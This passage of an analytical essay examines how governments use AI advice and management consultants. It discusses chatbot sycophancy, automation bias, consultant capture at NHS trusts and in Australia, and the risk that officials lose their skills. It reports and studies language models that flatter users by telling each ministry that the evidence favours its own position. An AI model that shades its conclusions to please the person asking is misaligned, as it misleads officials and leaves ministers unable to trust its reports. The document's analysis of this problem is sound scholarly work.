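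Most of what ministers ask about falls between these two subjects. There is evidence on whether AI regulation entrenches large companies, but far less consensus than on climate change, so a model that doesn't change its answer on climate change to agree with a minister may still do so on regulation.

### What developers have done

Developers do try to prevent political slant. OpenAI's published rules for its models include the heading "Don't have an agenda", and the company tests models on about 500 prompts, each written with five slants. Anthropic trains Claude to give opposing views equal depth and quality of analysis, according to *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Claude's system prompt also instructs it to use neutral terminology and avoid unsolicited political opinions. Fortune (2025) reported that on Anthropic's own test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok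 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

These tests mostly vary the request to check whether a model handles left-wing requests as well as right-wing ones. A model could score well by writing equally good briefs for both sides and still assure each side that the evidence supports its position. Timoneda points out that neither company explains, in its published statements on political topics, how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. Anthropic does examine sycophancy separately in the safety assessment it published with Claude Opus 4.5.

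### Whether the reader notices

Sycophancy would do little harm if officials checked what they read, but they can fall into automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer with too little scrutiny. Medaglia (2025), in *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI*, divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where an evaluator accepts an AI finding despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, where the evaluator doesn't look for problems because the system hasn't raised any. Research in aviation and medicine found that people skip their own checks most when they are busy. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) adds that language models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible than a bare score or warning.

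Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested this with people who do related work, giving 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. Those working alone got 49% right. The others saw suggestions that looked like a chatbot's, but the researchers had written them in advance and controlled how many were wrong. Caseworkers whose suggestions were at least 96% accurate got 76% right. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds.

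The caseworkers also ignored a lot of sound advice. When every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right, compared with 22% for those without help. They had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up, which an official could normally do.

People may also show selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype they already hold. Experiments in the Netherlands tested for both selective adherence and automation bias by giving participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants gave the algorithm's prediction no more weight than the expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias. But they were more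 likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whichever source it came from.

A later round with Dutch civil servants again found no automation bias, but it also found no selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which an algorithm had helped the tax authority wrongly accuse parents of benefit fraud. The scandal had probably made officials more alert to discrimination. These experiments are therefore not proof that officials accept only the algorithmic advice that suits them.

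The closest test with language models is evidence against the idea that people accept welcome advice more readily. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans discussed unfamiliar political topics and budget decisions with models that had a partisan slant. Their opinions and budgets moved towards the model's slant regardless of their own party. They might have resisted more on subjects where they already had firm views, which ministers usually have. If people do accept welcome advice more readily, sycophancy makes this worse, because people would have rejected some bad advice for being unwelcome, and a sycophantic model gives them less unwelcome advice.

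### Two ministries with the same model

Sycophancy is consistent with the finding that models make advice more alike, because homogenised framing affects which options and considerations appear in a brief, while sycophancy affects which option is ranked highest.

Suppose an environment ministry wants to reduce the fertiliser that washes into rivers, and an agriculture ministry wants to protect farmers' incomes. Officials in both ask the same model for advice, and it gives them the same three options: a tax on fertiliser, a legal limit on use per hectare, and payments to farmers who use less. But the environment official mentions dead fish and gets a brief concluding that the evidence favours the limit, while the agriculture official mentions farm closures and gets one concluding that it favours payments.

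When the cabinet sees both briefs, it may assume that the ministries have together tested the alternatives. But if neither brief includes buying out the farms closest to rivers, no ministry will argue for it. Ministries promoted their own policies long before AI, and their colleagues knew to discount what they wrote. Now each ministry may believe it has consulted an impartial source, and so be less willing to give way.

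A simple calculation shows how little the cabinet would learn. Suppose that one ministry is right, that each is equally likely to be, and that the model simply agrees with the user in a share *s* of cases. In the rest it judges the evidence, and gets it right 80% of the time. The probability of a verdict in the ministry's favour is then:

- s + (1 − s) × 0.8 if the ministry is right
- s + (1 − s) × 0.2 if it is wrong

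The first figure divided by the sum of the two gives the chance that a ministry with a favourable verdict is right.

| Share of answers that simply agree (*s*) | Chance the ministry is right, after a favourable verdict | Chance it is right, after an unfavourable verdict | Chance that both ministries get a favourable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 54% |
| 90% | 52% | 20% | 90% |

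The last column treats the two answers as independent. The 16% in the top row is therefore too high for two ministries using the same model, which would usually give both the same verdict if it ignored who was asking. If each ministry has a verdict in its own favour, the two cancel out and the cabinet learns nothing. An unfavourable verdict keeps its full value, because the model in this example disagrees with a user only because of the evidence. The percentages are invented, and real models mostly slant their answers by degrees instead of switching between honesty and flattery. Even so, an official has more reason to take a chatbot's answer seriously when it is unwelcome than when it is welcome.

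### Ministers who question the machine

Some people will argue that AI could make ministers harder to steer. Officials know more than their minister and can present a choice so that only one answer looks sensible. Ministers with a chatbot can ask what a term means at any hour, without embarrassment, and come to the meeting with objections that their officials' submission left out. Officials and political aides also have their own reasons to please a minister, and none of these studies compared them with AI models.

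*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) offers some support for this view. Most of its more than 4,000 American participants discussed policy proposals with one of six models, while the rest talked to one about travel. The researchers compared the results with earlier deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions competing experts and debates in small groups. Conversations about policy tended to move opinions in the same direction as the polls had. But the polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, and the chatbot conversations did not. A minister might therefore learn a lot from a chatbot without coming any closer to agreeing with her opponents.

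Whether a chatbot agrees with a user depends heavily on how she asks. When Timoneda's scripted users pressed for a direct answer on climate change, they didn't say which answer they wanted, and the systems that had wavered moved towards the scientific consensus. Grok moved by 0.85 points each time. Arguing seems to make systems more likely to agree with the user. Timoneda cites tests by Nogueira and colleagues in which sustained argument produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question. Ministers are practised at arguing, and they can argue with a chatbot for as long as they like.

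A minister can use a model's tendency to please its user by asking it for the strongest objections to her own plan. But she is more likely to ask for objections to advice she dislikes, and the model will probably find some even if the advice is sound. Her officials would then have to answer each one, including a few they should have thought of themselves.

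## What dependence on consultants has done to governments

Long before chatbots, ministers took advice from management consultants, who have a motive to please them because they depend on their clients for the next contract. Governments have bought this advice for long enough that researchers can study the effects. The worst outcome is usually called consultant capture, in which a government relies on outside advisers so much that they shape what it asks for and it can no longer judge their work.

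"Dependence on consultants" covers four different problems: conflicts of interest, demand that the adviser creates, hiring an adviser to approve a decision the government has already made, and losing the ability to judge the adviser's work. A government can have any one of these without the others, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the rest.

### Four problems under one name

A conflict of interest arises when an adviser also works for people who would profit from knowing or changing the government's plans. Between 2013 and 2016 Peter Collins, a tax partner at the accounting and consulting firm PwC, took part in confidential consultations with the Australian Treasury about new laws against tax avoidance. He signed several confidentiality agreements, then passed what he had learned to colleagues in Australia and abroad. Australia's Senate Finance and Public Administration References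 Committee found that this had put A$180 million of tax a year at risk. The committee described a desire to "aggressively monetise" government information (quoted in Needs, 2023, *PwC partners held ‘no regard for their obligation to confidentiality’*).

The public learned of this only in January 2023. In 2015, Tom Seymour, then head of PwC's tax and legal practice, had told senators that he had the utmost faith in his staff's ethics. He later became chief executive and lost the job after the scandal.

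The Treasury could have suffered this loss even if it had been excellent at judging advice. It consulted tax advisers because they know how companies avoid tax, and they know this because companies pay them to help. More expertise inside the Treasury would have reduced its need to consult them, but it would not have made them more loyal.

Managers also hire consultants to lend authority to a choice they have already made, or to take the blame for it. *Beyond hollowing out* (Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, 2023) describes both uses. They are hard to prove, because clients have no reason to record these motives and an honest review that happens to support the choice looks the same from outside.

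In 2017 Australia's Department of Human Services hired PwC to review Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully demanded money back from welfare recipients. A royal commission later found that PwC had largely drafted a report but never delivered a final version, and that the department had paid the firm anyway. Officials may have had reasons other than avoiding criticism for letting the work lapse. But if clients can quietly drop critical reviews, the public will mostly see the favourable ones.

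The clearest record of governments losing the ability to judge consultants' work comes from New South Wales. In 2023 the state's auditor-general found that government agencies had disclosed A$1 billion of consultancy contracts over five years without assessing the quality of the work. The agencies also had no strategy for when to use consultants, according to *NSW Government's use and management of consulting services*, the report of the parliamentary inquiry that followed. This doesn't prove that the agencies were unable to assess the work, since they might have had capable staff who were too busy or who saw no benefit in learning that they had wasted the money. But people who never assess consultants' work get no practice at it, so after a few years they may no longer be able to.

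The remaining problem is that advisers can create demand for their own work, because of how consultants earn their living. A consultant who finds a second problem while fixing the first may be helping the client, or may be presenting an ordinary difficulty as one that the firm has a product for. It is rarely possible to tell which from a single project, so researchers have looked for a pattern across many clients. The best data come from English hospitals.

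### What consultants did for English hospitals

England's National Health Service (NHS) runs its hospitals through trusts, public bodies that mostly decide for themselves whether to hire consultants. In *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency*, Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues followed nearly every general hospital trust in England over the four financial years from 2009-10 to 2012-13. Mergers reduced the number of trusts from 128 to 120. Trusts spent an average of about £1.2 million a year each on consultants, with amounts ranging from nothing to £5.6 million. Together they spent nearly £600 million over the four years.

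The study's main measure of efficiency was the NHS's Reference Cost Index, which compares what a trust spends on its mix of treatments with the national average for the same mix. A score of 100 is average, and a score of 110 means the trust's costs are 10% higher. As a check, the researchers also divided each trust's total spending by its number of beds. They then estimated how efficiency varied with consultancy spending, after allowing for the trust's previous efficiency, its size, its number of sites, whether it taught medical students, how busy it was, local competition and regional costs.

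On both measures, trusts that spent more on consultants were less efficient. Each extra £100,000 spent went with a rise of about 0.1 points in the cost index and, by the accounting measure, about £880 in extra costs. At the average level of spending, those extra costs come to roughly £10,600 a year on top of the fees.

These two estimates are hard to reconcile. At £1.2 million a year, the first implies that costs would be about 1.2% higher. The trusts' combined budget in 2012-13 was about £39 billion, or £325 million each, so the increase would be nearly £4 million per trust if the index covered all of a trust's spending. The direction of the result is therefore better established than its size. If the smaller figure is right, consultants did almost no harm beyond their fees, and the main finding is that hospitals got no measurable benefit from £600 million of spending. A minority of trusts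 did become more efficient. There was no significant effect on patients' ratings of their care.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues argued that spending on consultants made trusts less efficient, rather than inefficient trusts spending more on consultants. They gave three reasons. Their analysis allowed for each trust's past efficiency. Consultancy spending in one year predicted inefficiency in the next. When they reversed the analysis to test whether inefficiency predicted spending, they found no significant link. Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and Veronesi later told critics in the Health Service Journal that reverse causality was "really NOT an issue".

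That conclusion was too confident. A trust that expects a difficult reorganisation may hire consultants before its costs rise, so the timing can mislead. The team's own later work also weakens the third argument. *Beyond hollowing out* used six years of data, and in several of its statistical models, trusts that were ten points higher on the unit cost index spent roughly 17% more on consultants. In other models the link was not significant. Some trusts probably hired consultants because they were struggling, and the first study doesn't show how much of its result this explains.

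The consulting industry disputed this point and others. Consulting Point's *Management consultants in the NHS*, written in the voice of the Management Consultancies Association, argued that regulators often tell the weakest trusts to hire consultants. It also objected that the spending figures mixed interim managers with proper consulting projects, and that the researchers had not examined any projects. Haigh (2018), who works for a firm that researches the consulting market, asked in *Are management consultants really making the NHS worse?* how the study could judge work that was never meant to cut costs, or that would take years to show results.

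Some of these objections are better than others. The trusts' accounts use an official definition of consultancy, advice on "strategy, structure, management or operations", and record outsourcing and audit separately, though a temporary manager could still end up in the wrong category. Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and Veronesi did look for delayed benefits, but only one year later, which would miss the benefits of a new computer system. The industry's evidence is much weaker. Its often-repeated figure of £6 in benefits for every £1 in fees is based on what private-sector clients believed they had gained. The researchers offered to repeat their work with the industry's help.

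*The management consultancy effect* (Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022) found that heavy spending on consultants by NHS trusts predicted heavier spending later, even though efficiency had not improved. PolicyBristol's *A consultancy habit?*, a summary of the results for policymakers, puts the loss of efficiency at between 3.5% and 8%, depending on the measure. Trusts that outsourced services or used private finance to build hospitals did worse if consultants had advised them on it.

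The researchers call this demand inflation. Their figures fit that explanation, but they would also fit a trust billed every year for a three-year project, or one with a lasting shortage of some skill. Showing that consultants caused the repeat business would require evidence from the projects themselves, such as final reports that propose new work. Sturdy concedes that University of Bristol's *Research finds NHS’ use of management consultants is a harmful habit* offers only possible reasons for the habit, such as the prestige of big firms and consultants' reluctance to challenge their clients.

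In July 2018 the researchers asked the health secretary for a moratorium on consultants in the NHS until it had better controls. Their evidence supports making trusts justify each contract and publish the results. It is rather weak support for a ban, because the smaller estimate implies little harm and some trusts did benefit.

### The argument of *The Big Con*

The hospital results concern money. *The Big Con*, by the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington (2023), makes a broader argument. The "con" is a confidence trick, though in most cases not a crime. The evidence is stronger for some of the argument's premises than for others.

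One argument about dependence on consultants starts from the widely accepted claim that organisations learn by doing. A ministry that designs a benefit system finds out which rules confuse claimants and which databases do not match, and its staff use this knowledge on the next system.

Critics of the consulting industry argue that a ministry that pays someone else to do its work also gives up what it would have learned from doing it. This is uncertain, because clients can learn from consultants. Research by Wye and colleagues on the NHS bodies that buy health services suggests that this depends on whether the client has a plan for staff to work alongside the consultants and learn what they know. Defenders of the industry add that some skills are not worth keeping, such as expertise in port sales for a government that privatises a port once in thirty years.

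Mazzucato and Collington also argue that a firm can prosper by creating an impression of value, because clients find consultancy hard to evaluate. They add that if a project fails, the firm still collects its fee and the public bears the cost. Paying by results would reduce this problem, and the industry association reports that many of its members prefer such contracts. But public bodies often pay for time and materials, which rewards a firm for taking longer.

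Mazzucato and Collington conclude that a government that has stopped learning is less able to do the work or judge those who do it, so it buys more consulting and its capacity shrinks further. They would break this cycle by rebuilding expertise in the civil service, writing learning into contracts, and making firms disclose conflicts of interest. They accept some outside advice but don't want advisers to play a central role.

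*Beyond hollowing out* is the most direct test of this conclusion, and its findings contradict it. It examined about 125 hospital trusts a year from 2008-09 to 2013-14, when average consultancy spending nearly trebled. If consultants were replacing managers, trusts that spent more on consultants should have ended up with fewer managers, but they did not. Trusts with more managers for their size bought more consultancy, probably because managers hire consultants and benefit from the extra help. However, trusts where a larger share of managers did internal consulting work, such as planning and change projects, bought less.

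This evidence counts against the idea that consultants replace staff, but Mazzucato and Collington worry mainly about skill. A trust can keep all its managers while they forget how to do what consultants now do for them. Six years is also a short time for skills to disappear. Besides, hospital managers buy advice on running hospitals, whereas much of *The Big Con* is about governments that design policy. Marciano and Craft cite research on Australia's federal government which found that consultants' policy work grew continuously while in-house staff numbers stagnated. That fits *The Big Con* better than the hospital evidence does, although it doesn't show that one trend caused the other.

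### Inquiries and what followed

A French Senate inquiry helped make governments' use of consultants a political issue in March 2022, when it reported that ministries' spending on them had risen from about €379 million in 2018 to €894 million in 2021. The total passed €1 billion once other state bodies were included. The figures covered advice on computer systems as well as on strategy, so they are a better measure of how much the state relied on outside firms than of who influenced its policies.

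The other set came from an audit that the Australian government published in 2023. In 2021-22 its departments and agencies had spent A$20.8 billion on outside labour equivalent to nearly 54,000 full-time workers. Most of these people were contractors, agency staff or employees of outsourced services, and few gave advice. But the audit is relevant to advice because a cap on staff numbers had pushed agencies to buy labour whether or not it was cheaper. Agencies that cannot recruit analysts have to hire consultants even if they know they would be better off without them.

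Australia has since done the most to change course. Its government abolished the staffing cap and in 2023 set up an in-house unit, Australian Government Consulting, to do work that departments would otherwise have bought. PwC sold its Australian government business for A$1. The Senate's final report on the industry, in June 2024, made twelve recommendations. According to *Senate releases final consulting industry report after lengthy inquiry* (2024), these included publishing details of large consulting contracts, reconsidering the law on partnerships with more than 100 partners, and asking PwC to name everyone involved in passing on the tax plans.

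In January 2022, shortly before the Senate published its report on consultants, France's government told ministries to cut spending on strategy and organisation advice by 15% that year. The Senate then passed a bill to regulate consulting contracts.

Britain has been less consistent in controlling its use of consultants. Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and Veronesi (2024), in *Governing public sector use of external management consultancy*, list controls that governments introduced and then dropped, including an in-house consulting hub, a cap on fees, and a ban on the consultancy Bain over its conduct in South Africa. They blame a lack of lasting political will, since neither the officials who hire consultants nor the firms welcome scrutiny. In November 2024 a new government required ministers to approve any consultancy contract worth more than £600,000 or lasting more than nine months.

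These measures mostly address cost and capacity. They would not have stopped Peter Collins, who only needed to take part in a consultation. A spending limit also would not deter a minister who wanted a firm to endorse a plan already decided on and could get that endorsement for £500,000.

### How a government loses control of its advisers

Marciano and Craft's four forms of managing an advisory system help explain why some governments can reverse course more easily than others. The forms depend on whether elected politicians try to shape where their advice comes from, and whether they have the authority and resources to do so.

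| Form | Do ministers try to manage their advisers? | Do they have the discretion? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | Yes | Yes | New Zealand's government in 2018 lifted a cap on public service staff in order to rely less on consultants |
| Dependent | Yes | No | Britain spent almost £100 million on outside advice about leaving the EU without a deal, because departments lacked staff |
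| Laissez-faire | No | Yes | Four countries left the number of political staff in prime ministers' offices almost unchanged |
| Absent | No | No | Private bodies set standards for their own industries |

A government can hold several of these positions at once, and how it uses its power in one decade affects how much it has in the next. Reformers of the 1980s and 1990s used their authority to cut or cap the civil service and buy in advice from outside advisers they chose freely. Their successors inherited departments with fewer analysts and had to hire consultants when something urgent came up, so their authority was of the dependent form. Marciano and Craft warn that this dependence deepens as departments build their routines around outside firms, and that it can eventually erode a government's ability to exercise any authority over its advice, a condition they class as absent authority.

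None of the examples is a government that became completely dependent on consultants. The examples of absence come mainly from industry standards, and the cases are well-known ones chosen from four English-speaking countries, so they can illustrate each form but can't show how common it is. New Zealand's example also suggests that dependence need not be permanent, because its ministers still controlled the budget and could allow departments to recruit. But recruiting takes longer than lifting a cap, and new analysts need experienced colleagues to learn from.

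Officials' unrecorded use of chatbots is laissez-faire in these terms, because ministers could set rules for it and often haven't. It would become dependent if ministers later wanted to change how departments used AI and found that the work could not be done on time without it.

### How far AI advisers are like consultants

An AI adviser differs from a consultant in ways that affect all four problems. It costs very little, it is available at any hour, thousands of officials can use the same one at once, and it has no next project to sell.

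AI advice can also involve conflicts of interest, but they belong to the company that runs the model, not to the model itself. The company may hold what officials typed and may want something from the government. ChatGPT's answer to Peter Kyle, for instance, suggested collaborations with technology companies, of which OpenAI is one. The suggestion is a common one and doesn't imply a hidden motive. If a human consultant had made it, though, a critic could have asked who else was paying the firm and looked for emails, as investigators did with PwC. A model's answer leaves no such record of motive.

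The comparison between consultants and chatbots fails most clearly in how sellers drive demand. Many departments get chatbots through a subscription, so the provider gains little from one more question and has no partner whose promotion depends on repeat business. Providers do want customers to renew, and a chatbot that ends its answers by offering further help may well prompt another question. But price probably has a larger effect. A department that wants a consultant has to find the money and, usually, write a business case. An official can question a chatbot without doing either, so use can grow quickly even if nobody promotes it.

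That also makes the growth harder to study. The hospital research was possible only because NHS accounting rules require every trust to list consultancy spending separately in its accounts. An official's questions to a free chatbot do not appear in any accounts, so nobody could repeat the study for AI without first persuading public bodies to record how they use it.

For a minister seeking approval of a decision already taken, consultants are more useful in public and AI advisers are more convenient in private. Voters and colleagues have heard of the consulting firm, and it can take the blame if the plan fails, whereas few ministers would defend a hospital closure by citing a chatbot. In private, a minister can keep asking a sycophantic model until it produces an endorsement. A consultancy may flatter its client too, but it has a reputation to protect and has to put its name on the report.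 The likely result is less public endorsement and more private reassurance, which an inquiry would find much harder to detect.

The closest parallel between consultants and AI may be that governments lose the ability to judge the work they receive. A department that never evaluated its consultants is poorly placed to evaluate a model, and Australia's employment department had already published a Deloitte report without noticing its invented references. But consultants usually take over a whole project, while an official with a chatbot still does part of the work and can ask it to explain the rest, which could preserve more skill than outsourcing did. AI could also erode more skill, because consultants leave when the contract ends and seldom do the small daily tasks from which junior officials learn the job.

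AI could also reduce governments' reliance on consultants. Departments hire firms because they lack staff or time, need a specialist, or want an outsider's authority. AI can help with shortages of staff and time, and to some extent with specialist knowledge. For example, the Consult tool sorts consultation responses, a job that a department in a hurry might otherwise have contracted out. Ministers who want an outsider's authority would still need a firm, a commission or a respected academic.

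In the hospital findings, having more managers didn't reduce trusts' use of consultants, but having more managers with consulting skills did. So giving every official a chatbot may do less to bring work back in-house than giving good AI tools to a team that already does consulting projects there. The NHS has more such teams than its managers realise. The University of Bristol's *Improving NHS efficiency through internal management consultancy* (2026), the first national study of these teams, found them at every level of the service but no central record of who they were. Trusts may therefore pay outside firms for expertise that a neighbouring trust already has.

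Lower spending on consultants would not by itself show that a government had become more independent. Consultancies also use AI, and if it lets them cut their prices, departments may buy more from them. A department could also replace a consultant with an AI subscription and hire no additional staff. Its consultancy bill would fall, and so would its figures in an audit like Australia's, which counted outside workers and would have no reason to count a model. To find out whether work had returned to the department, auditors would need to ask who chose the options, who checked the evidence, and whether anyone in the department could explain the conclusion without the supplier's help.

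## Whether officials keep the skill to judge advice

Officials who can explain a conclusion without the supplier's help usually know the subject well enough to have reached or rejected it themselves. Their knowledge is part of a government's policy capacity, its ability to commission, produce, judge and use policy analysis. In *Policy capacity* (2015), Wu, Ramesh and Howlett divide this capacity into analytical, operational and political skills, and look for each in individual officials, in organisations and in the whole system around government.

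### What it takes to judge a brief

Suppose a model drafts a brief recommending that councils pay landlords a bonus for accepting homeless tenants, and cites a study where this worked. An official with analytical skill looks up the study and sees that it was done in a city with thousands of empty flats. An official with operational skill knows that councils often pay landlords late, and one with political skill remembers that a landlords' association walked out of a similar scheme. The model might miss all three points, particularly the last two if nobody wrote them down.

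| Level | What it includes | What a ministry needs to judge an AI brief |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Officials' own knowledge and experience | Someone who notices a misread study or a missing option |
| Organisational | A ministry's data, records, budget and routines | Time to check, access to the original sources, and a second reader who knows the subject |
| System | Universities, statistical agencies, parliament and outside experts | People elsewhere who can produce a rival estimate |

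The levels can fail separately. A ministry may have excellent analysts but give them only twenty minutes to read a brief. It can make up for some weaknesses with outside help, for example by telephoning a professor of housing economics. But somebody inside has to realise there is a question to ask, so individual analytical skill is probably the hardest part to replace. The framework shows where to look for capacity, but not how much is enough.

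### The expertise paradox

The Institute for Government argues that AI could make expertise both more valuable and harder to acquire. A model can gather the existing evidence, summarise it and propose a policy in seconds. Officials can still correct the model, exercise judgement and add knowledge that it lacks, but all of this depends on knowing the subject. Officials have traditionally learned their subjects by gathering and summarising evidence, so if models take over these tasks, fewer juniors will become experts. Juniors can't simply spend the time saved talking to nurses or housing officers, because without some grounding they won't know whom to ask or what to make of the answers.

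The argument depends most on the claim that juniors learn by gathering evidence, which is plausible. Someone who reads forty papers to write one paragraph finds out which studies everyone cites, which are poor, and where data are missing, and little of that appears in the paragraph. But juniors also spend a lot of time formatting tables and chasing approvals, and would lose little if a model did that work. The danger is greatest in offices that give the reading to a model and leave juniors the routine tasks.

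The institute proposes two solutions. Managers could reserve some basic tasks for juniors, which is inefficient but easy to start. Or the civil service could change how people learn, either by having senior officials teach juniors, as partners in law firms teach trainees, or by sending new recruits to work in public services before they make policy. The institute suggests reserving tasks at first while testing the bolder changes. It also suggests recruiting more people who have gained expertise by working in a field.

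Reserving tasks for junior officials may be difficult, because a junior who knows that a model could finish the job in a minute has little reason to spend two days on it, and a manager with a deadline has little reason to allow it. Apprenticeship needs experts with time to teach, so it works best before the number of experts falls.

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* lists the loss of officials' analytical and drafting skills as a risk, and recommends that institutions remain able to do the work without the model. Its three academic authors disclose that they used a model to help collect and synthesise their sources. They checked the result and take responsibility for it, which they could do because they are experts. If people rely on models instead of developing these skills, it is unclear where the next experts able to check the output will come from.

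### How a unit can lose its experts

Imagine a policy unit with 20 experienced analysts that loses 15% of them each year to other jobs and retirement. In the first year it loses three, so it stays the same size if three juniors become experienced enough each year to replace them. If *m* juniors mature each year, the number of experienced analysts changes as follows:

experts next year = 0.85 × experts this year + *m*

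The number of experts settles at *m* ÷ 0.15, where departures equal arrivals. If only one junior becomes an expert each year, the unit gradually shrinks towards 6.7 experts.

| Juniors who mature each year | Experts now | After 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 20 | 12.6 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 20 | 8.9 | 3.9 | 0 |

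These rates are invented, and the decline would start later than the table shows. If a junior needs five years to mature, and AI only affects the training of people who join from now on, the unit will still have 20 experts in five years, but only 12.6 in ten. If its head then notices and fully restores the old training, the number will keep falling for another five years, to 9.3, until the first recruits trained the old way mature. By year 20 it will have recovered only to 15.2.

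The head might well not notice, because the model would write the drafts the missing analysts used to write, and the unit would still send the minister as many papers as before. The papers might even read better. For a while the remaining experts would catch the worst mistakes by working harder. If the unit produces 200 papers a year and one expert reads each paper, 20 experts would read ten apiece, while 9.3 experts would read more than 21 apiece. The unit might discover the problem only when something unfamiliar happens, such as an outbreak of a new animal disease, and nobody can tell whether the model's confident answer is right.

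### Evidence from doctors, students and programmers

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from medicine. In a 2025 paper on the risk of "deskilling", Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. According to The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies*, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the centres adopted AI and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most, since every doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

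AI may not have caused the whole drop. The centres carried out 795 examinations in the study's first three-month period and 1,382 in its second, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. In the second period they found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations that did use AI, also below the earlier rate. Since these tools normally help doctors find more, the patients or the working conditions had probably changed as well.

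The result applies only loosely to policy work. A doctor has moments to spot a growth on a moving image, while an official can reread a brief and look things up. Policy analysts also rarely find out whether they were right, so they might lose skill without any measure like the detection rate to show it. And the Polish doctors seem to have lost a skill they already had, whereas the paradox mainly concerns juniors who never acquire it.

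Studies of learners are more relevant. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, that half averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill needed to check a model's work. The assistant saved its users only about two minutes, a difference that could have been due to chance. Some of them still scored well on the quiz, and they tended to be those who had asked the assistant to explain things.

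Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a similar difference among nearly 1,000 secondary school pupils in Turkey, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those who had only notes and textbooks, but 17% worse in a later exam without the chatbot. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of answers, which teachers had helped to design. They did 127% better than the textbook group in practice and about as well in the exam. The practice scores would have misled a teacher about what pupils had learned, just as a steady flow of papers could mislead the head of a policy unit about what staff had learned.

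In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), the most discussed experiment on writing with AI, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people to write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. After the first session, 83% of the ChatGPT group could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 11% of each of the other groups. The experiment was small and the essays had no consequences. But officials have to defend their submissions in front of ministers, and they will do it badly if they can't remember what the submissions said.

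These experiments were short, and none tested policy analysts. They support the claim that people learn less from a task when a model does the reasoning for them, and more when it makes them think. A quiz after an hour's work can't show whether years of relying on models would leave a ministry unable to judge advice.

Trials with officials have mostly not measured whether using AI affects their ability to judge advice. New Zealand's business ministry worked with a university centre in Wellington on using Copilot to draft replies to letters that ministers receive. The project was due to finish by the end of March 2026. The Policy Hub's *Artificial Intelligence* reported an interim finding that officials developed different ways of using Copilot depending on their experience and knowledge of the subject. This suggests that expertise may affect how well people use AI, but it doesn't show whether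 using AI affects expertise. A trial could test this by asking some of the officials, a year later, to answer a difficult letter without AI.

France tested a conversational assistant for ten months before it began giving one to all public sector workers. The assistant cut the time staff spent on writing by about 12% and on summarising by 16%, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026). These results concern speed, which is easier to measure and announce than skill.

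### Why the loss may matter less

Time saved by AI tools could improve policy if officials spent it well. The Institute for Government hopes they will visit the front line and build networks of people who can quickly tell them how a change is going. Judging by the French figures, current tools free a modest amount of time. An analyst who spends ten hours a week writing and five summarising would save about two of those hours, enough for a visit to a job centre every few weeks.

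Other work may fill those hours, such as answering requests that people produce with AI. A study by Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School in Berlin and others, described in The Straits Times, documented 84 cases in 11 countries of "agentic flooding", a surge in complaints, court claims and other requests produced this way.

AI could also teach. A junior official who doesn't understand a cost-benefit analysis can ask a chatbot to explain it repeatedly, which few would ask of a busy senior colleague. In a 2025 trial with 194 Harvard physics students, Gregory Kestin and colleagues found that students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active class on the same material, and in less time. This result and Bastani's suggest that the tool's design matters a lot. The assistants that governments buy are designed to finish tasks, and a tutor that withheld the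 answer would annoy an official facing a deadline. A ministry that wanted its recruits to learn could give them a different tool from everyone else.

Small ministries have the least skill to lose. Suppose one official in an island state covers fisheries, ports and climate. She has no time to read the research on port fees, and until now she may have relied on a consultant or on material from an international lender. An AI model can give her a summary of the research, a list of questions for the lender and a first check of the lender's figures. Her ability to judge advice has probably grown, even if she couldn't vouch for every line the model writes. A forecast based on London or Ottawa would overlook this gain, because her alternative is having no analyst at all.

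The most serious objection is that the old skill may stop being worth keeping. People gave up long division once calculators became reliable, and few accountants regret it. Models have improved very quickly since retired officials judged the models' briefing notes unhelpful, while the unit in the example takes ten years to lose half its experts. If models become better than any official at handling evidence before the experts have left, a government might lose them and still receive better advice.

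Officials may well be able to rely on AI for much of the analysis, as they rely on calculators for arithmetic. But arithmetic has one correct answer, while a brief also reflects a choice about whose problem matters and which options deserve space. Better models will make fewer factual mistakes, but they still can't report what a housing officer never wrote down, and they may still follow the user's lead. Checking one model with another would catch some errors, but fewer if both tend to make the same ones.

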